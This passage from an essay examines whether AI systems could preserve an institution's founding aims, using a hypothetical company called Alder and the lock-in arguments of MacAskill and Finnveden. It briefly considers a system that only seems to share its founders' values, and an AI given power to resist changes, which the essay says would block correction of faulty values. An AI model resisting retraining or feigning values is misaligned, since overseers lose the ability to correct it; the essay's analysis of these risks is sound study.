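Outside oversight may not speed up as much as AI research does. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold for the overall pace of progress to double, because progress also depends on computing power, which hasn't sped up as much. If she is right, researchers now do as much work in three months between meetings with a regulator as they once did in two and a half years, though they make only about as much progress as they once did in six months.

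### Could AI stop the decay?

Institutions change partly because they depend on people, who leave, die and choose successors with different values. Written rules help, but they record only a small part of what their writers thought. *AGI and Lock-in* describes how AI could remove these limits. An AI system could hold a detailed record of an institution's aims and apply it to situations nobody had foreseen. The institution could keep identical copies of the system in many places, using error correction to detect and repair damaged data. It could run a fresh copy of the original to check whether its working systems had drifted, and reset any that had. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

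Alder's founders might spend months answering thousands of questions about their safety promise while an AI system learns from the answers. Years after they leave, managers call a launch a "research preview" so that the promise won't apply. The board starts a fresh copy of the system, describes the launch and asks whether it counts as a release. The system can answer much as the founders would have, even if nobody at the company has ever met them.

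The method wouldn't have to be perfect from the start. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", a government that can secure its power for ten years uses that time to secure another twenty, then another forty. In the survival model, the chance of survival shrinks towards zero if the annual risk stays at 10%, but the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 81% if the risk starts at 10% and halves every year.

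The strongest claims in *AGI and Lock-in* apply to an institution with uncontested military and economic power. Alder has rivals and creditors, and is subject to a government. Its AI system could keep a perfect record of the founders' aims and still be unable to prevent a bankruptcy or a sale. Finnveden and colleagues also argue only that such lasting institutions are feasible, not that anyone is likely to build one.

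### Faulty values, new owners and mistaken aims

Developers do not yet know how to ensure that an advanced AI system holds the values they intend. Alder's system might have learnt to give answers its founders liked without adopting their values. In trying to preserve the founders' aim, Alder would then preserve this error. A system that keeps learning could also drift from values it once held.

Finnveden and colleagues reply that lock-in would need only human-level AI, and that a dominant institution could run very slow and expensive checks because it would have no competitors. This reply is fair for a world government, but it hardly applies to a company in a race. Lifland and colleagues write that companies are "not on track to align" the automated researchers they expect in 2027.

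Even if the system holds the right values, whoever controls it can retrain it, replace it or ignore its answer. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that an institution could be stable against everything except certain people's decisions. At Alder, those people would be the directors and whoever appoints them, so the promise would still depend on human successors. Alder could give an independent trust its own copy of the system and a veto over releases, but the trustees could change their minds too. Giving the system the power to resist changes would solve this problem, but it would also stop people from correcting the system if its values were faulty.

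If the aim itself is mistaken, preserving it could be worse than losing it. MacAskill points out that death has always limited how long any set of values stays in power, and that moral progress may partly depend on new generations growing up with different views. Finnveden and colleagues warn that an institution could keep even an incoherent set of values stable by preventing the philosophical progress that would expose the incoherence.

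In a passage from *What We Owe the Future* quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), MacAskill prefers open-minded values to narrow ones if some values must be locked in, but thinks removing the risk of lock-in altogether is "even better". On this view, one of the most valuable promises a developer could make is never to help anyone, including itself, fix society's values permanently.

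That promise would have to last as well. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution could make it last by resisting every change except those made through approved routes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Somebody would still have to decide at the start whose votes and reflection count.
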